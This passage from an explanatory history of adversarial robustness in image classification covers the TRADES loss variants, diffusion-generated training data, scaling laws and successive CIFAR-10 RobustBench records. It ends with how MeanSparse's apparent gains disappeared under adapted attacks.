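The best-controlled test used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without generated images and averaged the results over five runs. With PGD-AT, squared error raised AutoAttack accuracy from 48.39% to 49.41% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. With TRADES, it raised clean accuracy from 81.47% to 83.50%, while AutoAttack accuracy rose by 0.3 points, about the size of the spread between runs. Clipping the loss at a fixed threshold added another 0.1 to 0.2 points of robust accuracy. These gains are modest but probably real, since each loss had its own learning rate.

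The headline results used TRADES and a million DDPM images. Pang and colleagues compared them with the networks of Rebuffi's team, which had trained for 800 epochs in batches of 1,024. Their own trained for 400 epochs in batches of 512, with $\beta=4$:

| Data and network | Loss | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | KL (Rebuffi's team) | 85.97% | 60.73% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | Squared error | 88.10% | 61.51% |
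| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | KL (Rebuffi's team) | 86.94% | 63.58% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | Squared error | 88.57% | 63.74% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | KL (Rebuffi's team) | 59.18% | 30.81% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | Squared error | 62.08% | 31.40% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | KL (Rebuffi's team) | 60.46% | 33.49% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | Squared error | 63.99% | 33.65% |

Clean accuracy rose by 1.6 to 3.5 points, and robust accuracy by less than one point. Part of the robust gain on the smaller CIFAR-10 network was luck. Repeated runs with the same settings averaged 61.11% under AutoAttack, with a spread of 0.27 points, so the typical lead was about 0.4 points, not 0.8.

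The penalty weight explains some of the clean gain. These are the averages for the same network and loss:

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 86.64% | 60.78% |
| 4 | 87.89% | 61.11% |
| 2 | 89.28% | 60.13% |

Lowering $\beta$ from 6, the value used in the ResNet-18 tests, to 4 raised clean accuracy by 1.25 points without reducing robustness. At $\beta=6$, the lead over Rebuffi's team shrinks to 0.7 points in clean accuracy and almost nothing in accuracy under attack. On the other hand, the squared-error networks trained for half as many epochs, and the authors expected longer training and larger batches to help them too. The paper doesn't report results for a KL network trained on the same schedule with a lower weight, so we can't tell from it how much of the gain came from the loss.

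### Limited data

Pang and colleagues concede, citing Schmidt and colleagues, that a trade-off remains when training data are limited. They add that a network trained with SCORE would approach the true probabilities as the data grow. That claim applies only to SCORE, but they trained the networks in their tables to minimise the usual error with a different loss.

Results with extra images support the view that limited data cause much of the loss in accuracy. Gowal and colleagues' largest network, trained for longer and on 100 times as many generated images, beat the one from Rebuffi's team by 1.8 points in clean accuracy as well as under attack. Carmon and colleagues' extra photographs had also raised both accuracies. The two couldn't have risen together if CIFAR-10 behaved like the model of Tsipras and colleagues and the networks were already close to that model's limit. Networks still far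 from the limit can improve on both, so these gains don't rule out a smaller loss that no amount of data would remove.

### Earlier redefinitions

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues had already proposed changing the definition in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018). They judge a classifier against a reference labeller, such as a person. A change to the image counts as adversarial only if it turns the classifier's answer from right to wrong without changing the reference label. Pang and colleagues don't cite this paper.

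If the reference is the Bayes classifier, the best possible classifier, then minimising any weighted sum of clean and adversarial error gives a Bayes classifier, so there is no trade-off. Suggala and colleagues also proved that the usual definition has no trade-off when no perturbation allowed to the attacker changes the Bayes classifier's prediction. If no Bayes classifier meets that condition, putting enough weight on robustness leads to a less accurate classifier. Their definition uses predicted labels and SCORE uses probabilities, but the main argument is the same.

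They also showed that adversarial training is still needed under the new definition. When the data occupy only a thin slice of the input space, many classifiers are equally accurate on the data but behave differently just outside that slice. In one such model, ordinary gradient descent found a classifier that made no errors on clean data but had an adversarial error of at least 95%.

Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, questioned the use of a fixed attack size. They proved that if this size is even slightly too large for the data, the most robust classifier and the most accurate one can disagree on half of all inputs. They would instead require a classifier to keep its answer constant around each point as far as the Bayes classifier does. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) similarly aims for the most robust classifier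 that gives up no accuracy.

Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2021), in *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness*, attributed much of the dispute to people meaning different things by robustness. They preferred to define robustness separately from accuracy, so that a classifier that always gives the same answer is perfectly robust but inaccurate.

### What the right answer is between photographs

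All the definitions that depend on the truth at $x'$ are hard to apply in practice. Chowdhury and Urner point out that theirs can't be estimated directly from a sample because it depends on the Bayes classifier. SCORE requires label probabilities for images that no camera would produce, but CIFAR-10 has only one label for each photograph and none for its altered versions.

One option is to treat people's judgements as the true labels. A change of 8/255 seldom alters what a person sees, so under this option the usual definition is nearly right and the new one changes little. Suggala and colleagues cite user studies suggesting that CIFAR-10 labels can change when the limit is 0.1 of the pixel range, about 25/255, but say it was still unclear whether they change at the limits normally used.

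The other option is to use whatever label the statistics of photographs imply. If faint patterns that people overlook do predict the label, a cat with added dog-like patterns may count as probably a dog. SCORE would then reward a classifier for answering "dog", which would remove the trade-off under its own definition but let the attack succeed. The model of Tsipras and colleagues is exactly this case. Someone who wants protection from attackers would still want the answer "cat", and in that model getting this answer lowers clean accuracy however robustness is defined.

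### The debate up to 2026

Later theory has mostly made the conditions more precise. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) links the limit on provable robustness to uncertainty in the labels. It also notes that requiring the correct answer at every nearby point, as SCORE does, can be harder than requiring the same answer at all of them. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) studies a weaker requirement that allows a small share of nearby points to get a different answer.

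*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, still presents the trade-off as a theorem, but only for some distributions. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) cites Preetum Nakkiran's different explanation, that robust classifiers lose accuracy because the networks available are too simple. The paper builds on a result that adversarial training is equivalent to minimising the ordinary error plus a penalty on how much the classifier's answer varies over short distances. The constant classifier won in the line example because its answer never varies, so its penalty is zero.

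In experiments, robust networks are still less accurate on clean images than ordinary ones. *VanillaBench* compared 96 robust CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture, and the robust ones' clean accuracy was 7.6 points lower on average. For CIFAR-100 the average gap was 17.5 points, or 14.0 among the ten networks with an exact architectural match. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks averaged 93.65% clean accuracy, compared with 87.49% for all 98 on the leaderboard, so more robust networks also tend to be more accurate on clean images. The comparison doesn't match networks by training data, and it can't show whether the remaining gap is permanent.

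Within a single training recipe, a small gain in robustness can come with a large loss of clean accuracy. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) tested ReBAT, a remedy for robust overfitting, on an 18-layer network with and without a stronger training attack late in the run. At the best checkpoint, the stronger attack raised AutoAttack accuracy from 50.72% to 50.91% but lowered clean accuracy from 82.09% to 77.57%. New methods for reconciling robustness with clean accuracy were still appearing in 2026, including *Robust Alignment*.

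## 2023: better diffusion models and the CIFAR-10 record

By 2022, newer diffusion models were producing more realistic images than DDPM, and Wang and colleagues, including Pang, tested whether those images would also make classifiers more robust. They started from the method of Rebuffi's team at DeepMind, replaced the DDPM images with images from a 2022 model called EDM, and adjusted some of the settings. They used the existing TRADES loss in its usual KL form, although Pang had recommended squared error a year earlier. Their best network had 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack and 93.25% clean accuracy. By their account, no earlier adversarially trained network had passed both 70% robust accuracy and 90% clean accuracy without external data.

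### The recipe

EDM needs only about 20 steps to turn noise into an image. Without class labels, its FID on CIFAR-10 is 1.97, against 3.17 for DDPM, although Wang and colleagues couldn't tell the two models' images apart by eye. They used a class-conditional version, which generates images of a given class, so, unlike with DDPM, no classifier has to guess the labels afterwards.

To build a set of 1 million CIFAR-10 images, Wang and colleagues generated 500,000 images per class. They scored each image with an ordinary WRN-28-10 classifier and kept the top-scoring fifth of each class. For larger sets, they kept every image they generated.

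They then ran adversarial training on batches that mixed real and generated images. Real images made up 30% of each batch with 1 million generated images, and 20% with larger sets. An epoch was still 50,000 images. They used the TRADES loss with a penalty weight of 5 and ten PGD steps per image. They also used label smoothing of 0.1, a weight decay of 0.0005 and weight averaging at a rate of 1/200 per update.

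*Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* gives a reason that weight averaging works well with generated data. Averaging should help most when successive versions of the network are about equally good. Robust overfitting makes the later versions worse, which degrades the average, so anything that prevents overfitting should make averaging more useful.

### The records

Three of the records came from a WRN-70-16 trained for 2,000 epochs with 50 million generated images. These are accuracies under AutoAttack, alongside the best earlier results for the same architecture on RobustBench:

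| Data and attack limit | Earlier best without external data | Earlier best with external data | With EDM images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel value | 66.11% | 66.58% | 70.69% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel value | 34.64% | 36.88% | 42.67% |
| CIFAR-10, total (ℓ2) length 128/255 | 80.42% | 82.32% | 84.86% |

Clean accuracy also rose over the earlier networks without external data, from 88.74% to 93.25% on CIFAR-10 and from 63.56% to 75.22% on CIFAR-100.

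Generated images and real photographs give about the same result when their numbers are equal. A WRN-28-10 from Rebuffi's team reached 63.05% with 500,000 extra photographs, and one from Wang and colleagues reached 62.76% with 500,000 EDM images and half as many epochs. The networks that beat those with external data used many more images (on CIFAR-10, 50 million against 500,000 extra photographs), so their higher scores don't show that generated images are better than real ones.

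The 8-point gain on CIFAR-100 is larger than the gain on CIFAR-10 partly because nobody had yet trained on CIFAR-100 at that scale. The earlier network had used 1 million DDPM images and 800 epochs. With 1 million EDM images and only 400 epochs, the same architecture reached 38.69%, which accounts for about half of the gain, and the rest came with more images and longer training. On CIFAR-10, the same switch at 1 million images improved the WRN-70-16 by only 1.3 points. Class labels may explain some of the difference. The ordinary classifier that Wang and colleagues trained for labelling correctly labelled 96.15% of CIFAR-10 test images but only 80.47% of those in CIFAR-100, so guessed labels are probably much worse on CIFAR-100.

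For SVHN and TinyImageNet they used a WRN-28-10. The table includes earlier DeepMind results for comparison, and shows which photographs each generator had learned from:

| Data | Generated images | Generator trained on | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | none | – | 92.87% | 56.83% |
| SVHN | 1 million, DDPM | SVHN | 94.39% | 61.09% |
| SVHN | 1 million, EDM | SVHN | 95.19% | 61.85% |
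| SVHN | 50 million, EDM | SVHN | 95.56% | 64.01% |
| TinyImageNet | none | – | 51.56% | 21.56% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 million, EDM | TinyImageNet | 53.62% | 23.40% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 million, DDPM | full ImageNet | 60.95% | 26.66% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 million, EDM | full ImageNet | 65.19% | 31.30% |

The last two rows count as using external data because their generators were trained on full ImageNet. An EDM generator trained only on TinyImageNet's 100,000 training images added 1.8 points of robust accuracy, while one trained on full ImageNet added 9.7 with the same classifier, batch size and number of epochs. The share of real images in each batch also differed (four in ten against two in ten), but that is unlikely to explain an eight-point gap. On TinyImageNet, giving the generator more real photographs raised robust accuracy far more than using a generator to get more out of the existing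 ones, even though the extra photographs reached the classifier only through the generator's output.

### Where the ten points came from

In 2021 Rebuffi's team had reached 60.73% on CIFAR-10 with a WRN-28-10 and 1 million DDPM images. The new record was ten points higher, but it also used a much larger network, more images and longer training. Two intermediate runs by Wang and colleagues help to divide up the rise:

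| Network | Generated images | Batch size | Epochs | AutoAttack | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million, DDPM | 1,024 | 800 | 60.73% | – |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million, EDM | 1,024 | 800 | 63.96% | 3.23 |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million, EDM | 2,048 | 2,400 | 67.31% | 3.35 |
| WRN-70-16 | 50 million, EDM | 1,024 | 2,000 | 70.69% | 3.38 |

The three gains are almost equal, but each combines several changes. Going from 60.73% to 63.96% involved a new generator, a new source of labels and different training settings. The two networks may also have trained for different numbers of epochs. Gowal and colleagues also report 60.73% for this architecture with 1 million DDPM images, but give 400 epochs as their usual training length. If the DDPM network trained for 400 epochs, a fairer comparison is the EDM network's 63.35% after 400 epochs, a gain of 2.6 points.

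Between the 63.96% and 67.31% results, Wang and colleagues changed the number of images, the batch size, the number of epochs and the share of real images, and stopped selecting the best-scoring images. In another run, with 20 million images and batches of 2,048, the network scored 65.66% after 800 epochs. So about half of the gain came from tripling the epochs, and the rest from the other changes.

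The last gain, from 67.31% to 70.69%, is mostly due to the larger network. Increasing the set from 20 million to 50 million images made almost no difference to the WRN-28-10, which scored 67.14% and 67.17% after 1,600 epochs. The larger network also trained for slightly fewer epochs than the smaller one.

The size of each share depends on the order of the changes. Gowal and colleagues had already trained both architectures for 2,000 epochs on 100 million DDPM images, so their networks offer another route from 60.73% to 70.69%:

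| Change | Gain by way of the 2023 runs | Gain by way of the 2021 runs |
|---|---|---|
| New generator and settings | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| More images and longer training | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Larger network | 3.4 | 2.7 |

The new generator and settings added 3.2 points on a small network with 1 million images, and 4.6 on a large network with a long training run. The two large networks had the same architecture, batch size and number of epochs, but the EDM network used only half as many generated images. Better images and more compute evidently reinforced each other. By either estimate, more than half of the ten points came from using more images, longer training and a larger network.

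### Image quality and class labels

Wang and colleagues describe their training method as almost the same as the DeepMind one, and give the better images most of the credit. To test this, they varied the number of steps EDM took to remove the noise, which changes the quality of the images. For each setting they trained a WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs with 1 million generated images:

| Steps | FID, with classes | AutoAttack, with classes | FID, without classes | AutoAttack, without classes |
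|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.54 | 57.78% | 37.78 | 57.19% |
| 10 | 2.48 | 62.81% | 2.64 | 61.92% |
| 20 | 1.82 | 63.35% | 1.96 | 62.45% |
| 40 | 1.88 | 63.03% | 2.01 | 62.24% |

Robust accuracy follows FID closely in each version of the generator. Most of the change comes between five and ten steps, as the images go from poor to good. After ten steps, the differences are a few tenths of a point. Five runs of the 20-step setting varied by 0.12 points, so the small decline from 20 to 40 steps may be partly chance. Even the five-step images helped, since the same network scored 54.37% without generated images.

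Another experiment changed only the procedure a diffusion model used to remove noise. The model's weights, and so whatever it had learned from the 50,000 photographs, stayed the same. The new procedure generated more realistic pictures in about the same time, reducing FID from 10.06 to 2.98 and raising robust accuracy from 60.53% to 61.46%.

With 20 steps, class-conditional generation added 0.9 points of robust accuracy and 1.4 points of clean accuracy. FID can't explain all of this, because class-conditional images from ten steps gave better robust accuracy than unconditional images from 20 steps despite a worse FID (2.48 against 1.96). FID doesn't take labels into account, so more accurate labels are a plausible reason. Wang and colleagues didn't test the effect of the labels separately, for example by relabelling the class-conditional images with the classifier.

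These tests can be used to roughly break down the 3.2 points that the WRN-28-10 gained at 1 million images. The generator with an FID of 2.98 was about as good as DDPM by that measure, and training on its images gave 61.46%. Switching to unconditional EDM added 1.0 point, and class labels added another 0.9. If those gains carry over to 800 epochs, differences in training would account for the remaining 1.3 points or so. Label smoothing may be one of those differences, since it added 0.5 points in the new recipe and Rebuffi's team doesn't list it among its settings. Better images and labels therefore probably account for a little under two-thirds of the 3.2 points, though this estimate assumes that two different generators with similar FIDs produce equally useful training images.

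FID is less reliable for comparing different kinds of generator, as the 2021 StyleGAN2 results showed, or for comparing results across datasets. On SVHN, the new generator had an FID of 1.39, compared with 4.89 for the older DDPM. This was a much bigger improvement than on CIFAR-10, but with 1 million images and equal training, robust accuracy on SVHN rose by only 0.8 points.

### More images and the end of robust overfitting

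To see how many images were enough, Wang and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs with sets of different sizes. Every run processed the same number of images in total, and 35,000 of the 50,000 images in each epoch were generated whenever there was a generated set. That makes 14 million generated images over the whole run, so those in a small set came up many times. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy at the best checkpoint and at the end of training:

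| Generated images | Average appearances of each | Best checkpoint | End of training | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 54.37% | 45.29% | 9.08 |
| 50,000 | 280 | 55.71% | 48.85% | 6.86 |
| 100,000 | 140 | 58.85% | 53.42% | 5.43 |
| 200,000 | 70 | 59.91% | 59.11% | 0.80 |
| 500,000 | 28 | 62.76% | 62.77% | −0.01 |
| 1 million | 14 | 63.35% | 63.50% | −0.15 |
| 5 million | 2.8 | 64.05% | 64.05% | 0.00 |
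| 50 million | under 1 | 64.53% | 64.51% | 0.02 |

Robust overfitting shrank steadily as the set of generated images grew, and was gone by 500,000 images. Without generated images, the network's robust accuracy ended almost 60 points higher on training images than on test images. As the generated set grew, robust accuracy fell on the training images and rose on the test images, as one would expect if the network could no longer memorise its training set.

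In this experiment, using more distinct images also meant repeating each one less, so the results can't show which change prevents overfitting. The real photographs provide a partial check. In the longest run with 20 million generated images, real photographs made up a fifth of each batch, so each appeared about 480 times over 2,400 epochs. Robust accuracy was 67.31% at the best checkpoint and 67.30% at the end. In a run without generated images, accuracy peaked at epoch 86, after only 86 uses of each photograph, and then fell by almost ten points. So training on the same photographs hundreds of times doesn't cause overfitting if enough other images accompany them.

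Beyond 500,000 images the gains are small. Wang and colleagues suggest that a WRN-28-10 is too small to make use of more. The larger WRN-70-16 did benefit more from scale, gaining 5.2 points between training with 1 million images for 400 epochs and the longest runs, compared with 4.0 for the WRN-28-10. But the length of training also limits what this experiment can show, because a 400-epoch run draws only 14 million generated images and so never uses most of a set of 50 million.

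Extra generated images help more in longer training runs. After 1,600 epochs with batches of 2,048, the WRN-28-10 scored 66.34% with 5 million generated images and 67.14% with 20 million. After 400 epochs with smaller batches, the difference was only 0.2 points. By 1,600 epochs, each image in the set of 20 million had appeared about three times, and increasing the set to 50 million made no further difference.

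Early stopping therefore matters much less when there are enough generated images, and longer training helps instead of hurting. With 20 million images, robust accuracy rose from 63.69% after 400 epochs to 66.31% after 1,200 and 67.31% after 2,400. The last 800 epochs added only 0.2 points, so the WRN-28-10 was near its limit with this recipe. More EDM images were unlikely to raise its accuracy much further, whereas a larger network gained more than three points.

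Selecting images may not have mattered much either. The set of 1 million contained the best-scoring fifth of 5 million generated images, yet an unselected set of 5 million gave 0.7 points more with the same amount of training. Wang and colleagues didn't test 1 million images picked at random, so we can't tell whether selection helped at that size.

### Settings that work differently with more data

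Some of the advice from *Bag of Tricks* no longer applies when there are millions of generated images. That paper found that batches of 128 worked best without extra data and with a fixed learning rate. With 5 million generated images, Wang and colleagues found that AutoAttack accuracy rose with batch size, from 63.90% at 128 to 65.21% at 512 and 65.50% at 2,048.

They say that these runs lasted 400 epochs, but this is hard to reconcile with their other results. Elsewhere in the paper, a network trained for 400 epochs with 5 million images and batches of 512 scored 64.05%, more than a point below the 65.21% in the batch-size test. The batch-size runs may have been longer than stated. Their length matters because large batches mean fewer weight updates per epoch, about 25 at a batch size of 2,048 compared with 98 at 512. In 400-epoch runs with 20 million images, batches of 2,048 did slightly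 worse than batches of 512 (63.69% against 64.27%). Large batches probably help only when training is long enough to make up for having fewer updates per epoch.

CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image into another, also stopped helping. Without generated images, Rebuffi's team had used it to raise a WRN-28-10's robust accuracy from 54.44% to 57.50%, but with 1 million DDPM images, the team got 60.73% with or without it. With EDM images, CutMix lowered robust accuracy from 63.35% to 62.81%. Four other augmentation methods, including one designed for adversarial training, did no better than the standard small shifts and mirroring.

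CutMix and generated images seem to supply some of the same variety. The nine-point gain from 1 million EDM images, from 54.37% to 63.35%, therefore seems to overstate their benefit somewhat, because a network without generated images could have used CutMix instead. Measured from the 57.50% reached with CutMix, the gain is about six points. CutMix might still have helped Wang and colleagues' record run, since it had added 0.6 points on top of DDPM images on the WRN-70-16, and they tested augmentation only on the smaller network.

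The TRADES penalty weight also affected robustness less than in the original TRADES experiments. Raising it from 2 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 62.32% to 63.35% but lowered clean accuracy from 92.46% to 91.12%. Raising it to 8 lowered robust accuracy to 63.19% and clean accuracy to 90.25%. Generated data therefore reduced the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy within this recipe but did not remove it.

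### What the record cost

A simple way to compare training costs is to multiply the number of images processed by the number of weights in the network. A WRN-28-10 has 36 million weights and a WRN-70-16 has 267 million, 7.4 times as many. Wang and colleagues also report the time per epoch on A100 graphics processors (GPUs), which gives a second estimate:

| Run | AutoAttack | Images processed | Relative cost | Approximate GPU-hours |
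|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10, 800 epochs | 63.96% | 40 million | 1 | 180 |
| WRN-28-10, 2,400 epochs | 67.31% | 120 million | 3 | 550 |
| WRN-70-16, 2,000 epochs | 70.69% | 100 million | 18.5 | 2,650 |

Based on measured times, the record run needed about 14 times as much GPU time as the 800-epoch run, somewhat less than the factor of 18.5. It would have taken eight GPUs almost two weeks. Gaining the last 3.4 points of robust accuracy multiplied the computation needed for training by about five or six, while switching from DDPM to EDM images did not increase the computation needed to train the classifier.

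Four GPUs took about 11 hours to generate 5 million images with 20 sampling steps per image, or 44 GPU-hours. At that rate, generating 50 million images would add about 440 GPU-hours, a sixth of the time spent training the largest classifier. These figures exclude the compute used to train EDM, but anyone can reuse the published CIFAR-10 model.

Compute alone can't explain the improvement since 2020. The retrained TRADES network that led the leaderboard in *Bag of Tricks*, a WRN-34-20, reached 54.39% robust accuracy after 110 epochs. Measured as images times weights, the 2023 record took about 26 times as much compute to train. But the WRN-28-10 trained for 400 epochs with 1 million EDM images reached 63.35%, nine points higher than the TRADES network, with about 30% less compute, not counting the generator.

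Wang and colleagues call it inefficient to need millions of generated images for a dataset as small as CIFAR-10. One possible improvement is to use the diffusion model's internal representations as well as its generated images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that these representations are partly robust, and that training a classifier to align its own representations with them improves adversarial training across several datasets.

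## 2024 to 2026: scaling laws and the records since

The 2023 record combined a better generator with more images, a larger network and longer training, so it was hard to tell which of these to increase next. Language model researchers answer such questions with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many training runs that predict the results of larger ones. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reported that larger models don't become proportionately more robust. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues fitted scaling laws for adversarial training that include the quality of the generated images.

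### The fitted law

The team, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the US, kept the 2023 recipe and trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million weights. They trained each network on 5 to 100 million generated images, nearly all used only once, and no real ones. The images came from EDM, run with five different numbers of steps, and from two newer generators, so FID ranged from 35.54 down to 1.65.

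With $N$ for the number of weights, $D$ for the number of images and $F$ for the FID, the main fit is

$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}}+0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}$$

Here $L$ is the TRADES loss on test images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as it trains on more images. The third is a minimum loss that neither change can reduce, and it rises as the quality of the training images falls. A second fit converts the loss to robust accuracy as $1.2575-0.7496\,L$. This is accuracy under 40 steps of PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss, which tends to be about one point higher than under AutoAttack.

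The formula predicted losses well on two sets of images that Bartoldson and colleagues hadn't used to fit it. It fitted the worst images poorly, and the team left out small networks trained on very large sets, which did worse than the formula predicts.

### How efficient the 2023 recipe was

Adversarial training takes about nine times as much computation per image as ordinary training. Ten PGD steps take the equivalent of 20 forward passes (one forward pass is one run of the network on one image), the clean prediction that the attack needs takes one, and the weight update takes six. That makes 27, compared with about three for ordinary training. For these networks, the whole run takes about $7822\,ND$ floating-point operations (FLOPs).

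The 2023 record network had 267 million weights and processed 100 million images, using about $2.1\times10^{20}$ FLOPs. For the same compute and the best generator, the formula gives the lowest loss with a network about a third as large (about 93 million weights) that processes nearly three times as many images (about 290 million).

Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training a WRN-82-8, with 79 million weights, on the same budget. It reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 70.69% for the 2023 network. By the formula, only about 0.4 points of that gain come from the better balance, and another 0.3 from newer generators. The bigger benefit is that the network needs less than a third as much compute to run.

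The best balance between network size and number of images also depends on image quality. The best network size grew roughly as the 0.73 power of compute with the worst set of images, and as the 0.56 power with images from one of the newer generators. Better images therefore make it worthwhile to use more of the compute budget on extra images.

### The 2024 record and one extrapolation

For their largest run, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a WRN-94-16, with 366 million weights, on 500 million images. They drew these from 300 million distinct generated images and mixed in one real photograph for every seven generated ones. The network had 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% clean accuracy. The run used $1.4\times10^{21}$ FLOPs, about seven times as many as the run that set the 2023 record.

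With these sizes and an FID of 1.65, the three terms of the formula are 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561. Their sum is 0.695, which corresponds to 73.6% robust accuracy. This prediction is probably about a point too low, since the measured 73.71% comes from the harder AutoAttack test. The formula predicts a gain of 3.1 points since 2023, close to the actual 3.0. About 2.5 of the predicted points come from processing five times as many images, and roughly 0.3 each from the larger network and better generators.

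To extrapolate to ten times the compute, multiply both the weights and the images by $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.16. The first two terms fall to 0.045 and 0.058 while the floor stays at 0.561, so the predicted accuracy is 76.0%. The table gives this and other cases, along with predictions from a refit that includes the small networks:

| Change to the record run | Main fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6% | 73.8% |
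| 10 times the compute | 76.0% | 76.2% |
| 100 times the compute | 77.8% | 78.0% |
| Unlimited compute | 83.7% | 83.7% |
| Same compute, FID of 0 | 78.0% | 77.6% |
| Unlimited compute, FID of 0 | 89.8% | 89.0% |

Perfect images would therefore help about as much as a hundredfold increase in compute. But no generator in the study had an FID below 1.65. An FID of 0 also wouldn't guarantee useful images, since a generator that only copied its training photographs would score close to 0.

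The two columns agree closely because both use the same formula, and the uncertainty is much larger than the gap between them. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a power law with no floor, and a third formula in which poor images limit the benefit of adding more. At $10^{25}$ FLOPs, about 7,000 times the compute of the record run, and an FID of 1.76, the three formulas predict losses that convert to 88%, 80% and 79% robust accuracy. The conversion to accuracy adds further uncertainty, because even the largest run used to fit it had a loss of about 0.73 by the main fit, and the ceiling depends on extending the line to 0.48.

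### What people see in the attacked images

The formula's ceiling of about 90% could be an artefact of the fit, or it could exist because about a tenth of the attacked images no longer show their original class. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images that the record network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the team classified the attacked versions, marked each answer as high or low confidence, and then classified the originals. GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, also classified the attacked versions.

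The three people got about 64% of the attacked images right on average, 25% lower than their score on the originals. GPT-4 got 44% right. If people also recognised all 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%.

The researchers called an image valid if at least two of the four participants named its class, or if one did so with high confidence. 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. In 39% of these, most participants made the same wrong choice as the network. For example, one attacked photograph of a horse looked like a dog. The rest were too unclear to recognise.

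To score 100%, a network would have to match the benchmark's labels even where they no longer describe the picture, for example by answering "horse" for a picture that people see as a dog. This also weakens the assumption behind Pang and colleagues' 2022 redefinition of robust error, that the most probable label stays the same under every change the attacker is allowed to make.

Both figures are about 90%, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The human figure assumes perfect performance on images that nobody in the study looked at. The attack also targeted the network, and an attack aimed at people might fool them more often. But people got more than a tenth of the unaltered originals wrong, so some of their errors came from small, unclear photographs. The testers were few and belonged to the research team.

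Without the 727 invalid images, the record network's score rises to 79.49%. The network had misclassified all 727, so removing them could only raise its score. This correction doesn't directly apply to other networks, because AutoAttack makes new images for each one.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ FLOPs even with unlimited perfect data, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. The estimate is very sensitive to the fit. With the published constants, which are rounded to two decimals, the formula levels off at 89.8%, below the human level of 90.46%.

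### The record from 2020 to 2026

The table lists the successive records on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, leaving out results that fell below an existing record under a stronger attack. The compute figures are estimates from $7822\,ND$, where the number of images processed is known:

| Date | AutoAttack | Network | Extra training images | Training FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, still standing in early 2020 | 59.53% | WRN-28-10 | 500,000 photographs | unknown |
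| 2020 | 60.04% | WRN-28-10 | 500,000 photographs | unknown |
| October 2020 | 65.88% | WRN-70-16 | 500,000 photographs | unknown |
| March 2021 | 66.58% | WRN-70-16 | 500,000 photographs | unknown |
| 2023 | 70.69% | WRN-70-16 | 50 million generated | $2.1\times10^{20}$ |
| 2023 | 71.07% | modified WRN-70-16 | 50 million generated | about $2\times10^{20}$ |
| 2024 | 73.71% | WRN-94-16 | 300 million generated | $1.4\times10^{21}$ |

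The gain to 60.04% came from a method that perturbs the network's weights as well as the images during training. Peng and colleagues' 71.07% network used the 2023 training recipe with a modified architecture. Its lead of 0.4 points is small for a single run. The 2024 network was still in first place on 2 April 2026.

These networks are all deterministic and add nothing at test time to hide gradients, so AutoAttack is a reasonable test for them. RobustBench lists the lowest robust accuracy found by any attack, and for the last three networks it matches the AutoAttack score. This match doesn't show that someone designed an adaptive attack for each network. On CIFAR-100, a newer attack lowered the 2023 network's score only from 42.67% to 42.66%.

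In June 2024, Amini and colleagues proposed MeanSparse, which seemed to set a higher record without further training. It adds an operation to the activation functions of a trained network. The operation replaces any value close to its average over the training images with that average. The idea is that these small variations contribute little to accuracy but give an attacker something to exploit.

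Wherever the operation outputs a constant, its gradient is zero, so an ordinary attack gets no information from that part of the network. A standard way around this is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real operation when computing the prediction but uses a smooth substitute when computing the gradient. RobustBench gives results for AutoAttack's two versions of PGD with this change, and RobustBench has the same comparison for CIFAR-100:

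| Base network | Base, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, modified WRN-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases, the gain disappears and the network scores lower than the original. MeanSparse therefore appears to have made the attack less effective without making the network more robust.

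The same thing had happened with a 2021 network that added a neural ODE block, which computes its output by solving a differential equation, to an existing network. It scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, which would have been a record by almost five points. Its score fell to 64.20% on adversarial examples transferred from the original network, lower than the original's 66.56%.

### Using the diffusion model's internal representations

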